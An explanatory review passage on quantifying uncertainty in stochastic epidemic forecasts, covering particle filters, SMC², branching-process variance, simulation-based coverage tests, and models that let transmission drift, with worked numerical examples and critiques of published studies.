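A basic particle filter treats the fixed parameters as known. Giving each particle its own parameter values at the start does not work well for long, because resampling eliminates values and never creates new ones. Eventually all the particles have nearly the same parameters, whether or not the data justify it.

Particle MCMC combines the two algorithms by proposing parameters as in ordinary MCMC, then running a particle filter through all the data to estimate their likelihood. On each day, the average weight of the particles estimates the probability of that day's count given the earlier ones. The logarithms of these averages add up to the estimated log-likelihood used in the acceptance rule. The estimate is random, but the algorithm still converges to the correct posterior, though more slowly if the estimate is very noisy.

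Each proposal requires a complete filter run. This is manageable with small models. Steyn and colleagues used 1,000 particles per run and fitted their simplest model to 100 days of New Zealand data in about ten seconds on a laptop. They then drew 100 parameter values from the posterior and ran a filter with 1,000 particles for each, which combines uncertainty about the parameters and the current state. Rerunning every filter whenever a new count arrives can take too long if the simulator is slow or the epidemic is long.

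SMC² (sequential Monte Carlo squared) updates estimates of both the parameters and the epidemic's state as data arrive. *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for Online Inference in Stochastic Epidemic Models* (Temfack and Wyse, 2025) describes it as a filter of filters, in which each outer particle holds a possible set of parameter values and has its own inner particle filter for the epidemic. When a new count arrives, every inner filter advances, and parameter values that predicted the count well gain weight. When too few outer particles hold most of the weight, typically once their effective number falls below half the total, the algorithm resamples them and uses particle MCMC to propose new values. This restores the variety that a basic filter loses. *Real time analysis of epidemic data* (2019) applied a related combination of particles and MCMC to foot-and-mouth disease in Cumbria.

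Proposing new parameter values takes the most computation, because the algorithm has to run an inner filter over the past data for each one. Temfack and Wyse run this filter over only a recent window of data. For COVID-19 in Ireland, they used 1,000 parameter values, 500 simulated epidemics for each, five proposals per value and an 80-day window. An update that proposes new values then requires 200 million simulated days. Without the window, such an update at the end of the year would require more than 900 million. With the window, processing 365 days of data took less than five hours on a desktop computer.

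The window is an approximation that assumes the fixed parameters are constant and that older data would hardly change which proposals the algorithm accepts. In simulated epidemics, shorter windows gave estimates close to those of the full method, with slightly wider intervals. On Irish data, the model followed three waves but missed a sudden drop in reported cases in January 2021. Its 95% intervals contained the observed cases in a 21-day forecast, but this was a single forecast, and the paper gives conflicting dates for when the fitting data ended.

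SMC² also cannot make up for a lack of data. In one of the simulated epidemics, the estimates stayed very uncertain for about the first 20 days and became precise only as the peak approached. Until then, the forecast depends heavily on the prior, whichever algorithm the forecaster uses.

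## Mathematical analysis of chance in transmission

The example in the previous section covered only one generation, so the effects of chance had no time to build up. Over several weeks, a few extra infections lead to more, so the effect of chance depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty*, derive equations for this build-up. They argue that forecasts which include only parameter uncertainty greatly underestimate the risk of very large epidemics. The argument holds best for small outbreaks and short horizons, and the way they combine parameter uncertainty with chance probably makes their historical examples look more dramatic than they should.

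### The branching process and its variance

In a branching process, each infected person infects others independently, so an outbreak grows like a family tree. Chance decides how long each person stays infectious, when they infect others and how many they infect. Someone infected on day l causes infections on day t at the rate

ρ(t) × ν(t − l)

where ν describes how infectiousness changes during an infection, and ρ(t), which is close to the reproduction number R, is the level of transmission in the population. Infections can happen one at a time, which makes the number of people each person infects Poisson for a given infectious period. They can also happen in clusters, which makes it negative binomial.

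An earlier paper, *Unifying incidence and prevalence under a time-varying general branching process*, derived the average course of such an outbreak, which follows a renewal equation. Penn and colleagues show that the variance follows one too. Let M(t, l) and V(t, l) be the mean and variance of the number of people infectious on day t in an outbreak that one person started on day l. With slightly simplified notation,

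V(t, l) = A(t, l) + ∫ c × M(t, l + u)² × w(u) du + ∫ V(t, l + u) × w(u) du

Here w(u) is the expected rate at which the first person causes infections u days after their own, allowing for the chance that they are no longer infectious. The constant c is 1 if infections happen one at a time and larger if they cluster. The variance has three parts:

- A(t, l) comes from the first person's infectious period. Someone who isolates early has less time to infect others.
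- The first integral comes from the number and timing of the people they infect. Each of those people starts a smaller outbreak with expected size M, so one infection more or less changes the total by about M.
- The second integral adds up the variance within those smaller outbreaks.

V appears on both sides, so the variance of an outbreak depends on the variance of the outbreaks inside it. The same build-up is easier to see one generation at a time:

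next variance = R² × current variance + σ² × current mean

where σ² is the variance in the number of people one person infects. This follows from the law of total variance, which *Dynamics of Stochastic Epidemics on Heterogeneous Networks* (2013) also uses to find the variance of each generation. The first term is inherited: if R is 1.2, a chance surplus of 10 infections becomes a surplus of 12. The second term is new chance in the current generation.

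Variance from one wave of an epidemic can carry over into the next. Penn and colleagues calculate an example in which ρ rises and falls between 0.4 and 2.4, and nobody is unusually likely to infect others. The second wave is smaller than the first on average but has a larger variance, because its size depends on how large the first wave happened to be.

### Overdispersion without superspreading

Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and each infected person infects a Poisson number of others with mean 1.2. The first generation has a mean and variance of 1.2. The second has a mean of 1.44 and a variance of 1.44 × 1.2 + 1.2 × 1.2 = 3.17, more than twice the mean. By the fifth generation, the variance is 7.4 times the mean. The variance grows faster than the mean because an extra early case also adds any later infections that descend from it.

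Penn and colleagues prove that this happens in general, provided the outbreak can spread beyond the people the first case infects. They leave the first case out of the count because it is certain. They use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that a variable infectious period cannot lower the variance. The remaining terms add up to at least the mean, because the square of a whole number is never smaller than the number.

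This is compatible with the simpler assumption in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (2020) that the variance of new infections is a fixed multiple of their mean. That relationship applies to one time step when past infections are known. A forecast several steps ahead must also account for uncertainty about the infections in between. Adding independent noise to each day of a deterministic curve ignores how chance variation on one day affects later infections, and it led to poor interval coverage in simulations for *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025).

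Superspreading has a large effect, although Penn and colleagues conclude that it matters less than explosive growth. With R = 1.2 and a dispersion of 0.5, σ² is 4.08 instead of the Poisson value of 1.2, so the variance from chance is 3.4 times as large in every generation. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (2020) reports 10,000 simulations for each distribution, in which outbreak sizes also varied much more with a negative binomial than with a Poisson.

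### SARS in Hong Kong and COVID-19 in the UK

The first historical example is the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in Hong Kong. Penn and colleagues fitted a Bayesian renewal model to 114 daily counts of people developing symptoms, with ρ following a random walk. They then forecast from day 60, when the 95% interval for ρ was 0.38 to 0.83. The forecast that included only parameter uncertainty contained the later counts, but they estimated that the true uncertainty was 1.3 times as large.

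Simulations also covered the whole outbreak from its beginning. With ρ held at the upper end of its interval, the outbreak could have died out or grown to more than six times its observed size. With ρ held at the lower end, the worst outcome was about as large as the real epidemic.

The second example is a forecast of UK COVID-19 deaths as it could have been made on 16 March 2020, without reliable death data. The simulation starts on 31 January and assumes a basic reproduction number between 2 and 4 and a 0.9% risk of death per infection. The range from parameter uncertainty alone contained the actual number of deaths. With chance included, deaths could have been more than four times the actual number. If all transmission had stopped on 17 March, deaths among people already infected could still have reached 2.5 times the actual number.

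For the day-60 SARS forecast, Penn and colleagues fix ρ at each end of its 95% interval and run simulations with each value. Averaging over the posterior would have included extreme values of ρ only in proportion to their probability. The paper's description suggests that they then took the outer limits of both sets of simulations. If so, the result combines an unlikely ρ with unlikely chance events in transmission and is wider than a 95% interval.

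Under a normal approximation, if parameters contribute a standard deviation of a and chance contributes b, averaging gives √(a² + b²), while adding one range to the ends of the other gives a + b. When a and b are equal, the second interval is 41% wider and contains 99.4% of outcomes. A ratio of 1.3 from adding the ranges means that b = 0.3a, and averaging would give a ratio of only 1.04. Real outbreak sizes are skewed, so 1.04 is not a corrected estimate, but adding the ranges could account for much of the 30% increase in width. The forecast also keeps ρ constant after day 60, which makes its interval too narrow if transmission changes.

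The sixfold figure is even more extreme, because ρ would have to be at the upper end of its interval every day. Small differences in transmission compound, so even without chance variation, the tenth generation has 4.7 times as many infections at R = 1.4 as at R = 1.2. The sixfold figure describes a bad scenario at the start of the outbreak, not the likely error of a forecast.

In the UK example, the range for the reproduction number comes from published estimates, and the upper limit again combines high transmission with bad luck. The model's treatment of dispersion works in the opposite direction. With a dispersion coefficient of 0.53, the variance in the number of people each person infects is R(1 + 1/0.53), or 5.8 when R is 2, whereas the formula in the previous section, R + R²/k, gives 9.5 for k = 0.53. If the published coefficient was meant for that formula, the simulation has too little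 superspreading.

### How the variance grows with horizon and epidemic size

To compare chance with parameter uncertainty, suppose 100 people are infected, the dispersion is 0.5, and R is constant but uncertain, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After n generations, the variance from parameter uncertainty is, by linear approximation, (100 × n × 1.2ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.1)². The variance from chance follows from the formula for successive generations.

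| Generations ahead | Mean infections | Variance from chance | Variance from parameters | Full standard deviation relative to parameters alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 408 | 100 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 144 | 1,077 | 576 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 173 | 2,139 | 1,866 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 207 | 3,785 | 4,778 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 249 | 6,296 | 10,750 | 1.26 |

Chance contributes more variance than parameter uncertainty for the first three generations, and less after that. Chance effects vary between generations and partly cancel out, whereas an error in R pushes every generation in the same direction. By the fifth generation, the linear approximation somewhat underestimates the variance. If R is normally distributed, chance contributes a variance of about 7,700 and uncertainty in R about 12,300, so chance still accounts for a little under 40% of the total.

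As in the one-generation example, starting with 10,000 infections multiplies the chance variance by 100 and the parameter variance by 10,000. After five generations, the two variances are about 630,000 and 107 million, so leaving out chance narrows the interval by only 0.3%. *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026) likewise notes that models without chance may be less suitable for small populations and short periods.

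This conflicts with Penn and colleagues' claim that leaving out chance becomes a more serious error as the horizon lengthens or the epidemic grows. In the example, the missing part of the standard deviation grows with the horizon, from 13 infections to 27, but shrinks as a share of the total. Starting with 10,000 infections instead of 100 raises the missing part only from 27 infections to 30 after five generations.

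In an outbreak that starts from a single case and keeps growing, the variance is eventually proportional to the square of the mean. Penn and colleagues show in their supplement that when a forecast starts in the middle of a large epidemic with known infection times, the variance is the sum of the contributions from everyone already infected, so a hundred times as many infections gives only ten times the standard deviation.

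The comparison depends on R being equally uncertain in both epidemics, even though larger counts should make it easier to estimate. If the forecaster estimated R only by comparing 10,000 infections with the infections they caused, and counted both perfectly, the standard deviation of R would be √(4.08/10,000), or 0.02. Parameters and chance would then contribute equally to the uncertainty in a one-generation forecast, as they would for any number of infections. Chance becomes negligible in a large epidemic only if something other than small numbers makes R uncertain, such as changes in testing or a poorly known generation interval. Such problems are common, so 0.1 is a plausible standard deviation, but a model that ignores them could estimate R very precisely and still have to include chance to get its intervals right.

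### Sustained growth and early luck

Penn and colleagues say that chance would matter less if ρ stayed above 1 for a sustained period. They consider this rare, because immunity, behaviour and interventions tend to keep ρ near 1. The example with 100 initial infections and R = 1.2 supports the claim that chance matters less under sustained growth. The standard deviation from chance never exceeds about 41% of the mean, however long growth continues, while the standard deviation from parameter uncertainty increases by about 8% of the mean with every generation and passes 41% at the fifth.

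The mathematics behind the condition comes from *Approximating the epidemic curve* (Barbour and Reinert, 2013), which proves that, in a large population, an outbreak that avoids early extinction settles into a nearly deterministic course after a random delay. Early luck mainly moves the curve earlier or later. A fourfold difference in UK deaths by a given date is therefore equivalent to a shift of two doubling times. The simulation treated the death count as unknown, so it had to allow for every possible delay. A forecaster with reliable counts could see most of the shift in the data, leaving only later luck uncertain.

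Chance is not always important when ρ is near 1. If R is 1, again with a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are 100 infections, chance adds 300 to the variance each generation. The parameter variance is 100 times the square of the number of generations, so the two are equal after three generations. With 10,000 infections, the variance from chance is only 3% of the parameter variance after one generation. Many epidemics reach R = 1 at their peak, when infections are most numerous.

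Chance remains more important in a declining outbreak than in a growing one. Ten generations after 100 infections, it accounts for about 41% of the variance if R is 0.8, compared with 17% if R is 1.2. It therefore makes sense to include chance in a forecast made near the end of an outbreak, like the one for SARS, even if the figure of 1.3 overstates how much chance widened the interval.

### Why a derivation cannot establish calibration

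All these variances describe epidemics that the model generates. Penn and colleagues point out that the model could understate real variation, because culture and behaviour add randomness, or overstate it, because contact networks and geography limit who can infect whom. The model also assumes that people behave independently, although they copy one another. Steyn, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A decision-theoretic framework for uncertainty quantification in epidemiological modelling*, note more generally that uncertainty calculated within a model applies to the real world only if the model is correct. They add that each epidemic happens only once, which makes its inherent variability hard to measure.

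Calibration has to be tested on many forecasts. In Hong Kong, the narrower interval already contained the outcome, so widening it could not improve coverage. If intervals should be 1.3 times as wide and errors were normal, the narrower 95% intervals would contain about 87% of outcomes in the long run. Reliably distinguishing 87% coverage from 95% would take roughly 75 independent outcomes.

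## Simulation experiments in which the truth is known

A computer can simulate hundreds of epidemics in a day, whereas independent outcomes from real ones accumulate slowly. The researcher chooses parameter values, simulates an epidemic, turns its early part into incomplete case counts and hides the rest. They then fit the forecasting method to the early counts and compute intervals for the hidden ones. Repeating this for many simulated epidemics gives the method's coverage. The researcher also knows the true reproduction number (R) and reporting probability, so they can check intervals for these too, which is impossible in a real outbreak.

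The meaning of the result depends on whether the researcher fits the model that generated the data or a deliberately wrong one.

### Fitting the model that generated the data

Suppose a simulation draws each epidemic's parameters from the forecaster's prior, and the forecaster fits the same model that generated the epidemic. Given the early counts, the hidden parameters then follow exactly the posterior distribution, and the future counts follow the predictive distribution. A 90% interval therefore contains the truth 90% of the time, apart from small rounding effects because counts are whole numbers. If coverage is clearly lower, something is wrong with the computation, such as an MCMC chain that has not converged or an approximation that is too crude. The same reasoning holds even for an absurd model of disease, so good coverage in this test is no evidence that the model resembles a real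 epidemic.

The 90% figure is an average over the prior. Suppose we use the gamma prior from the first worked example, with mean 2, and have so few data that the daily values of total infectiousness Λ add up to only 3. The 95% interval for R then contains the true value 97% of the time if that value is 2, but only 88% of the time if it is 5. A researcher who simulated every epidemic with R = 2 would therefore overrate the method. Li, Dushoff and Bolker (2018) avoid this in *Fitting mechanistic epidemic models to data* by drawing new parameters from the prior for every epidemic.

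Li and colleagues simulated 100 epidemics of 15 time steps, fitted models to the first 10 steps and forecast the total number of cases in the last five. Only part of the population could catch the disease, and only some infections were reported. Both infection and reporting followed a beta-binomial distribution, in which the probability varies at random from step to step, so the counts vary more than they would with a fixed probability. When they fitted the model that had generated the data, close to 90% of their 90% intervals contained the true total. With 100 epidemics, the standard error of that figure is 3 percentage points.

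The experiment also fitted the same models with three software packages, which in principle should have given the same answers. JAGS gave poor estimates of the share of the population at risk, even though the researchers lengthened the chains to as many as a million iterations to reach convergence. With real data, they would not have known which package to trust. The share at risk is hard to separate from the reporting probability, because lowering either one makes the observed epidemic smaller.

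Zimmer, Yaesoubi and Cohen (2017), in *A Likelihood Approach for Real-Time Calibration of Stochastic Compartmental Epidemic Models*, used simulated outbreaks of a new virus to test a faster approximation. The approximation uses a normal distribution to describe random variation in transmission from one weekly count to the next. After each count, it keeps only the most probable state of the epidemic for each set of parameters, which leaves out some of the uncertainty about how many people are currently infected. The method outperformed three others in most scenarios. One treated weekly counts as independent Poisson numbers. Another was a particle filter that moved its particles forward deterministically, so the result is not evidence against the stochastic particle filters described earlier.

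Accurate predictions can still come with intervals that are too narrow. The 2017 algorithm can work with a fixed list of candidate parameter values, so it has the same weakness as a basic particle filter. Zimmer, Leuba and colleagues (2019) presented an extended version in *Accurate quantification of uncertainty in epidemic parameter estimates and predictions*. In simulations, its intervals had close to the intended coverage for the basic reproduction number R₀, the duration of infectiousness, forecasts one and three weeks ahead, and the timing and height of the peak. The researchers then applied it to influenza in ten US regions and, using Google searches, in 119 cities between 2003 and 2014. They reported accurate predictions, but this does not show that the intervals had the intended coverage on real data.

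*Local dynamical survival analysis and human sensor networks* (2026) repeated a simulation 500 times, with five-day observation windows that began on day 5, 15, 25 or 35. The intervals for the numbers of susceptible and infected people contained the true values at close to the nominal rate. The example forecast relied on 5,000 people acting as "human sensors", and the researchers do not expect similar performance outside such ideal conditions.

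### Bayesian and frequentist intervals

Frequentist methods treat parameters as fixed unknowns and use no prior. A common one, the parametric bootstrap, finds the best-fitting parameters, simulates many datasets from them, refits the model to each dataset and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (Karami, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared the parametric bootstrap with Bayesian fitting by MCMC. Both approaches used a deterministic SEIR model, which extends the SIR model by adding a group of people who are infected but not yet infectious.

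Karami and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population of 100,000, one with R₀ = 2 and one with R₀ = 1.5, and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of five cases a day. They fitted each epidemic with frequentist and Bayesian methods, using the data up to each of five dates, and forecast the next 10 and 30 days. For the faster epidemic, both methods had trouble with the 30-day forecast from day 50, when the data were still too sparse to determine the parameters. From day 70, just after the peak, the frequentist 95% intervals contained none of the later counts in the 10-day forecast and 30% in the 30-day forecast, while the Bayesian intervals contained all of them in both.

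The frequentist parameter estimates for day 70 were noticeably biased. The fitted model was the right one, and noise of five cases is tiny compared with a peak of more than a thousand a day, so the search for the best fit may have settled on the wrong values. The way the intervals were constructed could also have contributed to the failure on day 70. Karami and colleagues describe them as coming from the spread of the refitted curves, with no noise added to the future counts. In the slower epidemic, all methods gave reliable short-term forecasts just after the peak, so forecasts made in that phase do not always fail.

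Each of these coverage figures is a share of 10 or 30 consecutive days in one epidemic. One misplaced curve can miss all ten days, so 0% coverage represents one bad forecast, not ten. For the same reason, 100% coverage is only weak evidence that the Bayesian intervals were well calibrated.

The simulations also show little about the effect of priors. One set of priors allowed the transmission, incubation and recovery rates to take any value from 0 to 25 with equal probability. The other was centred on the true values, which lay between 0.25 and 1, but had a variance of 100. Both left the rates almost unconstrained. A test of confident but wrong priors would have been more informative, since such priors are the danger when a new disease appears.

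Karami and colleagues also used narrower priors based on earlier research for four historical epidemics: influenza in San Francisco and in Cumberland, Maryland, in 1918, plague in Bombay in 1896–97, and COVID-19 in Switzerland. Bayesian forecasts tended to be more accurate before the peak, particularly with uniform priors, and frequentist forecasts did well after it. The Bayesian approach usually represented uncertainty better, although the frequentist approach often had the better (lower) weighted interval score. The Swiss analysis set the population at 47.3 million, more than five times the actual figure, so its results deserve less weight.

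Bayesian methods may have a greater advantage when much of the epidemic is unobserved. *Comparing Bayesian and frequentist inference in biological models* (Mohammed, Karami and Chowell, 2026) fitted the same models to four real datasets using Bayesian and frequentist methods. The frequentist approach did well when the data covered every quantity in the model, as with 21 years of lynx and hare numbers, or when a simple growth curve described reported cases of mpox or vaping-related lung injury. The Bayesian approach did better for COVID-19 in Spain, where the model included unreported infections and people who were not yet infectious. When such groups are unobserved, many combinations of parameters can produce similar case counts, and a Bayesian forecast averages over them.

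That explanation is plausible, but only one of the four datasets came from an epidemic with hidden states, and that dataset also differed from the others in size, reporting frequency and number of parameters. Simulating one epidemic and varying how much of it is hidden would isolate the effect of observation.

### Leaving out variation on purpose

Li and colleagues also fitted simpler models to their 100 epidemics. These models kept the same basic assumptions about transmission, but some had the wrong kind of random variation or too little of it.

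| Extra variation in the fitted model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
| --- | --- |
| In transmission, of the same form as in the simulation | Close to 90% |
| In transmission, but as a negative binomial | About 80% for forecasts and the reporting probability |
| In reporting only | About 80% for most parameters; about 40% for the reporting probability in one version |
| None | Low for every quantity |

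Leaving out extra variation causes the same problems as assuming deterministic transmission, but in a milder form. The parameters look too certain and the simulated future varies too little, even though infections and reports are still random in the model.

Li and colleagues conclude that extra variation in just one of the two processes is often adequate for short-term forecasts. With only ten observations, a model can account for variation in transmission by allowing extra variation in reporting, and vice versa. Still, a 90% interval with 80% coverage misses twice as often as intended. The negative binomial result shows that adding variation of the wrong form does not always restore coverage.

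### Why cumulative counts give false precision

King and colleagues tested the effect of fitting a deterministic model to cumulative case counts, a more serious error that was common in early outbreak modelling. They simulated 39 weeks of an epidemic with a stochastic model, 500 times at each of three levels of reporting noise. They then fitted the deterministic version of the model separately to the weekly and cumulative counts. Both fits gave roughly the right R₀ on average, but with cumulative counts, nominal 99% intervals contained the true R₀ only about 25% of the time.

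As a simpler, invented example of how this happens, suppose weekly counts have a constant mean of 50 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. After 20 weeks, their average has a standard error of 10/√20 = 2.2. Fitting a straight line from zero through the cumulative counts gives a slightly worse estimate of the mean, with a true standard error of 2.4.

The analyst's standard error is too small. Ordinary least squares treats the 20 cumulative counts as independent, but the totals overlap, so the errors for weeks 19 and 20 have a correlation of 0.97. Because the counts lie close to a smooth line, the calculated standard error is only about 0.3. The 99% interval extends about 0.8 cases either side of the estimate, when it should extend more than 6, and it contains the true mean a little under a quarter of the time. That is close to the 25% found by King and colleagues, but the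 match is partly coincidence, since their epidemics grew and their model was more complicated.

Fitting a deterministic model to cumulative counts makes forecast intervals too narrow for two further reasons. Cumulative counts are smooth, which makes reporting look far less noisy than it is, so the forecast adds too little noise to future reports. A deterministic model also leaves out randomness in transmission, so its uncertainty grows too slowly with the forecast horizon. For the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone, King and colleagues compared a forecast made this way with one from a stochastic model fitted to weekly counts. The stochastic model's interval for R₀ was only somewhat wider, but its forecast was much more uncertain.

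The 25% is the coverage of frequentist intervals for a parameter, not of Bayesian prediction intervals. A Bayesian analysis that treated cumulative counts as independent would have the same problem, because the error is in the likelihood and a weak prior would not correct it.

### When the transmission model is wrong

The effect of assuming the wrong noise distribution is relatively easy to test because there are only a few standard distributions. A transmission model can be wrong in many more ways, for example because people change their behaviour, immunity fades or the infection spreads through local clusters. A simulation can test one such error at a time, and its result depends on the size of the error the researcher chooses. Zimmer and colleagues included tests with a misspecified model in their 2017 experiments. Such tests help to compare methods, but a method can perform better than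 others under a chosen error and still have intervals that are too narrow for a real epidemic.

Simulation can also help detect errors in a model of real data. After fitting their stochastic model to Ebola cases, King and colleagues simulated 500 epidemics from it and measured how strongly each week's cases correlated with the previous week's. In Guinea, in Liberia and in the region as a whole, the real correlation was higher than in almost all the simulations, so the model produced too much variation from week to week. The model assumed even mixing, but cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone came from shifting local hotspots.

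The model passed this check for Sierra Leone, but more severe tests cast doubt on it there too. The check needs no future data, so a forecaster can run it before issuing a forecast. It can show that a model is wrong, but not how much wider the intervals should be.

### One pair of methods on simulated and real epidemics

Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, tested the same two methods on simulated epidemics and on COVID-19 deaths in London. A physics-informed neural network is trained both to reproduce data and to satisfy a set of equations. Here the equations came from a deterministic epidemic model with 16 age groups, so the trained network could quickly calculate the epidemic curve for any plausible R₀. An MCMC algorithm then found the values of R₀ that fitted the observed counts.

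The competing method simulated a stochastic version of the same model directly and kept 1,000 parameter sets whose epidemics resembled the data. A simple baseline took the latest count as its central forecast and based its uncertainty on past weekly changes.

To simulate the epidemics, Rama and colleagues calculated a deterministic curve for a population like London's and added negative binomial noise to the weekly infections. They made forecasts one to four weeks ahead in 27 successive weeks of the slower epidemic and 17 of the faster one. The London test used weekly deaths from the first wave, with 18 forecasts at the shortest horizon and 15 at the longest.

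| Test | Forecasts per method | Neural network: 50% and 90% intervals | Stochastic model: 50% and 90% intervals | Baseline: 50% and 90% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, R₀ = 1.5 | 108 | 34% and 55% | 81% and 100% | 33% and 58% |
| Simulated, R₀ = 2 | 68 | 21% and 32% | 96% and 100% | 41% and 59% |
| London deaths | 66 | 8% and 39% | 18% and 44% | 62% and 79% |

Each row comes from a single epidemic with overlapping forecasts, so these percentages are much less precise than the number of forecasts suggests.

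In the simulations, both methods used the correct equations but the wrong noise model. The neural network's fitting procedure assumed Poisson noise, which implies a standard deviation of 316 for a week with 100,000 infections. The actual standard deviation was about 10,000, because the simulated counts had reporting noise of about 10%. The method therefore probably underestimated the uncertainty in R₀. Its forecast intervals also left out reporting noise and included only parameter uncertainty.

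The stochastic model's intervals were too wide. Rama and colleagues attribute some of the width to chance in transmission, which the model included but their simulated epidemics did not. But chance alone would change an epidemic that starts with 1,000 infections by only a few percent, whereas the upper limit of a 90% interval could reach four to six times the observed count early in the growth phase. A more likely cause is that the method matched the early data loosely and so accepted a wide range of values for R₀ and the initial number of infections.

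Despite these faults, both methods had much lower weighted interval scores than the baseline in the simulations. In London they did much worse than the baseline, with scores 2.6 times as high for the neural network and 3.9 times as high for the stochastic model. Both assumed constant contact patterns and transmission rates, although the government imposed a lockdown and people changed their behaviour during the wave. From the growth phase to the peak, their forecasts were typically about twice the observed deaths one week ahead and four to seven times as high three or four weeks ahead. The intervals were often wide but in the wrong place. The stochastic model's 90% intervals contained every outcome in the simulated epidemics but fewer than half in London.

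Rama and colleagues then repeated the London test using only the latest five weeks of data, weighted equally. The neural network's 90% intervals contained 62% of the outcomes, up from 39%, while the stochastic model's results hardly changed. Discarding old data helps a constant-transmission model fit new conditions after a change, but its forecasts still assume that transmission will not change again.

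## Retrospective tests of models that allow for their own error

Both models in the London test assumed constant transmission, and more data would not have corrected that assumption. Bayesian updating only shifts probability among the parameter values the model allows. If none of them is right, the posterior distribution still narrows around the one that fits best.

A forecaster can allow for such errors within a single model by letting transmission drift over time or by adding a term for model discrepancy. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory developed a series of influenza models of this kind and tested them retrospectively, by forecasting past seasons from the data up to a given week.

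### Growing certainty about a wrong value

Suppose R was 1.4 in the first half of an observation period and 0.8 in the second, and the daily values of total infectiousness Λ add up to 500 in each half. The expected counts are then 700 and 400 cases. A forecaster who assumes constant R and uses the gamma prior from the first worked example gets a posterior with mean 1.10 and a 95% interval of 1.04 to 1.17, which contains neither true value of R. In an epidemic ten times as large, the interval narrows to 1.08 to 1.12.

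If tomorrow's Λ is 100, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 89 to 132 cases, but the true expected count is 80, so the interval will contain the outcome about one time in six. In the larger epidemic it will almost never contain the outcome, because the posterior narrows as cases accumulate while the best-fitting value stays just as far from the truth.

### Letting transmission drift

The simplest remedy replaces the constant R with a random walk:

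log Rₜ = log Rₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with εₜ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The drift size σ is the typical proportional change in R per step, so σ = 0.1 means changes of about 10%. Because R drifts, old counts carry less information about today's R, and the posterior for R cannot narrow indefinitely.

The choice of σ also sets the width of the forecast. If each step is one generation of infections, the variance of the logarithm of infections n generations ahead is

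σ² × n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6

because the first change in R affects all n generations, the second affects n − 1, and so on. The table shows the resulting 95% intervals for an epidemic with 1,000 current infections and R known to be 1 today. It leaves out chance in transmission and immunity.

| Drift size σ | One generation ahead | Two generations ahead | Four generations ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
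| 0.05 | 910 to 1,100 | 800 to 1,240 | 580 to 1,710 |
| 0.1 | 820 to 1,220 | 650 to 1,550 | 340 to 2,930 |
| 0.2 | 680 to 1,480 | 420 to 2,400 | 120 to 8,560 |

Doubling σ squares the ratio of the upper limit to the median. Two forecasters with the same data and the same estimate of R could therefore publish very different intervals. Estimating σ from past variation in R helps only if R will vary about as much in the future. A lockdown that cuts R from 2.5 to 0.8 changes log R by 1.14, which is more than 11 standard deviations if σ is 0.1.

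New Zealand's forecasters have also used a Gaussian process, which is a more general way to model a quantity that drifts over time. It specifies how strongly values at different times correlate. In many versions, uncertainty about log R levels off far from the data, whereas in a random walk it keeps growing.

A modeller who knows why transmission changes can include the cause. In *Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks*, the basic reproduction number depends on humidity q(t):

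R₀(t) = exp(a × q(t) + b) + R₀min

This can account for seasonal changes, but a forecast then also needs future values of humidity.

Letting the transmission rate drift over time improves a model's fit to case counts but does not necessarily make its estimates of transmission accurate. *Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for the Transmission Dynamics of COVID-19* (2020) constructs two epidemics that have the same starting conditions and identical daily confirmed cases but quite different reproduction numbers. When confirmed cases are the only data available, a drifting transmission rate can compensate for errors in other parts of the model.

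### The 2017 state-space SIR model

In *Forecasting seasonal influenza with a state-space SIR model* (2017), Osthus, Hickmann and colleagues allowed the epidemic to depart from the SIR curve at random each week. A state-space model separates the hidden state of the epidemic from the observations. Let θₜ be the shares of the population that are susceptible, infectious and recovered in week t, and yₜ the observed share with influenza. The model is

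yₜ ~ Beta(λIₜ, λ(1 − Iₜ))

θₜ ~ Dirichlet(κ × f(θₜ₋₁, β, γ))

where Iₜ is the infectious share and f moves the SIR equations forward by one week. The beta distribution describes a number between 0 and 1, and the Dirichlet distribution describes several shares that add up to 1. Larger values of λ mean less observation noise, and larger values of κ keep the epidemic closer to the SIR curve. If the curve predicts that 2% of people will be infectious next week, the standard deviation around that prediction is 0.14 percentage points for κ = 10,000 and 0.44 for κ = 1,000.

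This noise changes the state of the epidemic, but the transmission rate β and recovery rate γ stay constant within a season. Early data often cannot determine these rates well enough to predict the peak. Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Forecasting Applications*, describe an example from the 2017 paper in which two SIR curves fit the early data almost equally well but have peaks that differ by 30% of the population.

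The formula for the peak shows why this can happen:

peak infectious share = I₀ + S₀ − (γ/β) × [1 + log(βS₀/γ)]

Here S₀ and I₀ are the initial susceptible and infectious shares of the population, and βS₀/γ is the initial reproduction number. If S₀ is 90% and I₀ is 0.1%, a reproduction number of 1.2 with a recovery rate of 1 a week gives the same early growth as a reproduction number of 1.4 with a recovery rate of 0.5 a week. At the peak, 1.4% of the population is infectious in the first epidemic and 4.2% in the second.

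The 2017 model therefore uses past influenza seasons to set a prior on the size and timing of the peak, and derives β and γ from that size and timing. Murph and colleagues report that the prior is centred on a peak of 1.44% near week 18 of the season, with standard deviations of 0.6 percentage points and four weeks. The prior also requires an epidemic to occur and to peak within 35 weeks. The abstract of the 2017 paper states that the results "critically depend" on the prior. Early in the season, the predicted peak comes largely from previous years' data.

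Murph and colleagues also corrected a mismatch in the original model, which treated weekly new illness as if it were the number of people currently infected. For the 2010–11 season, the correction changed the estimates of β and γ and narrowed the forecast intervals from week 13, but barely changed those from week 22. The original model could forecast well even if its β and γ were not the real infection and recovery rates.

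### Discrepancy shared across seasons

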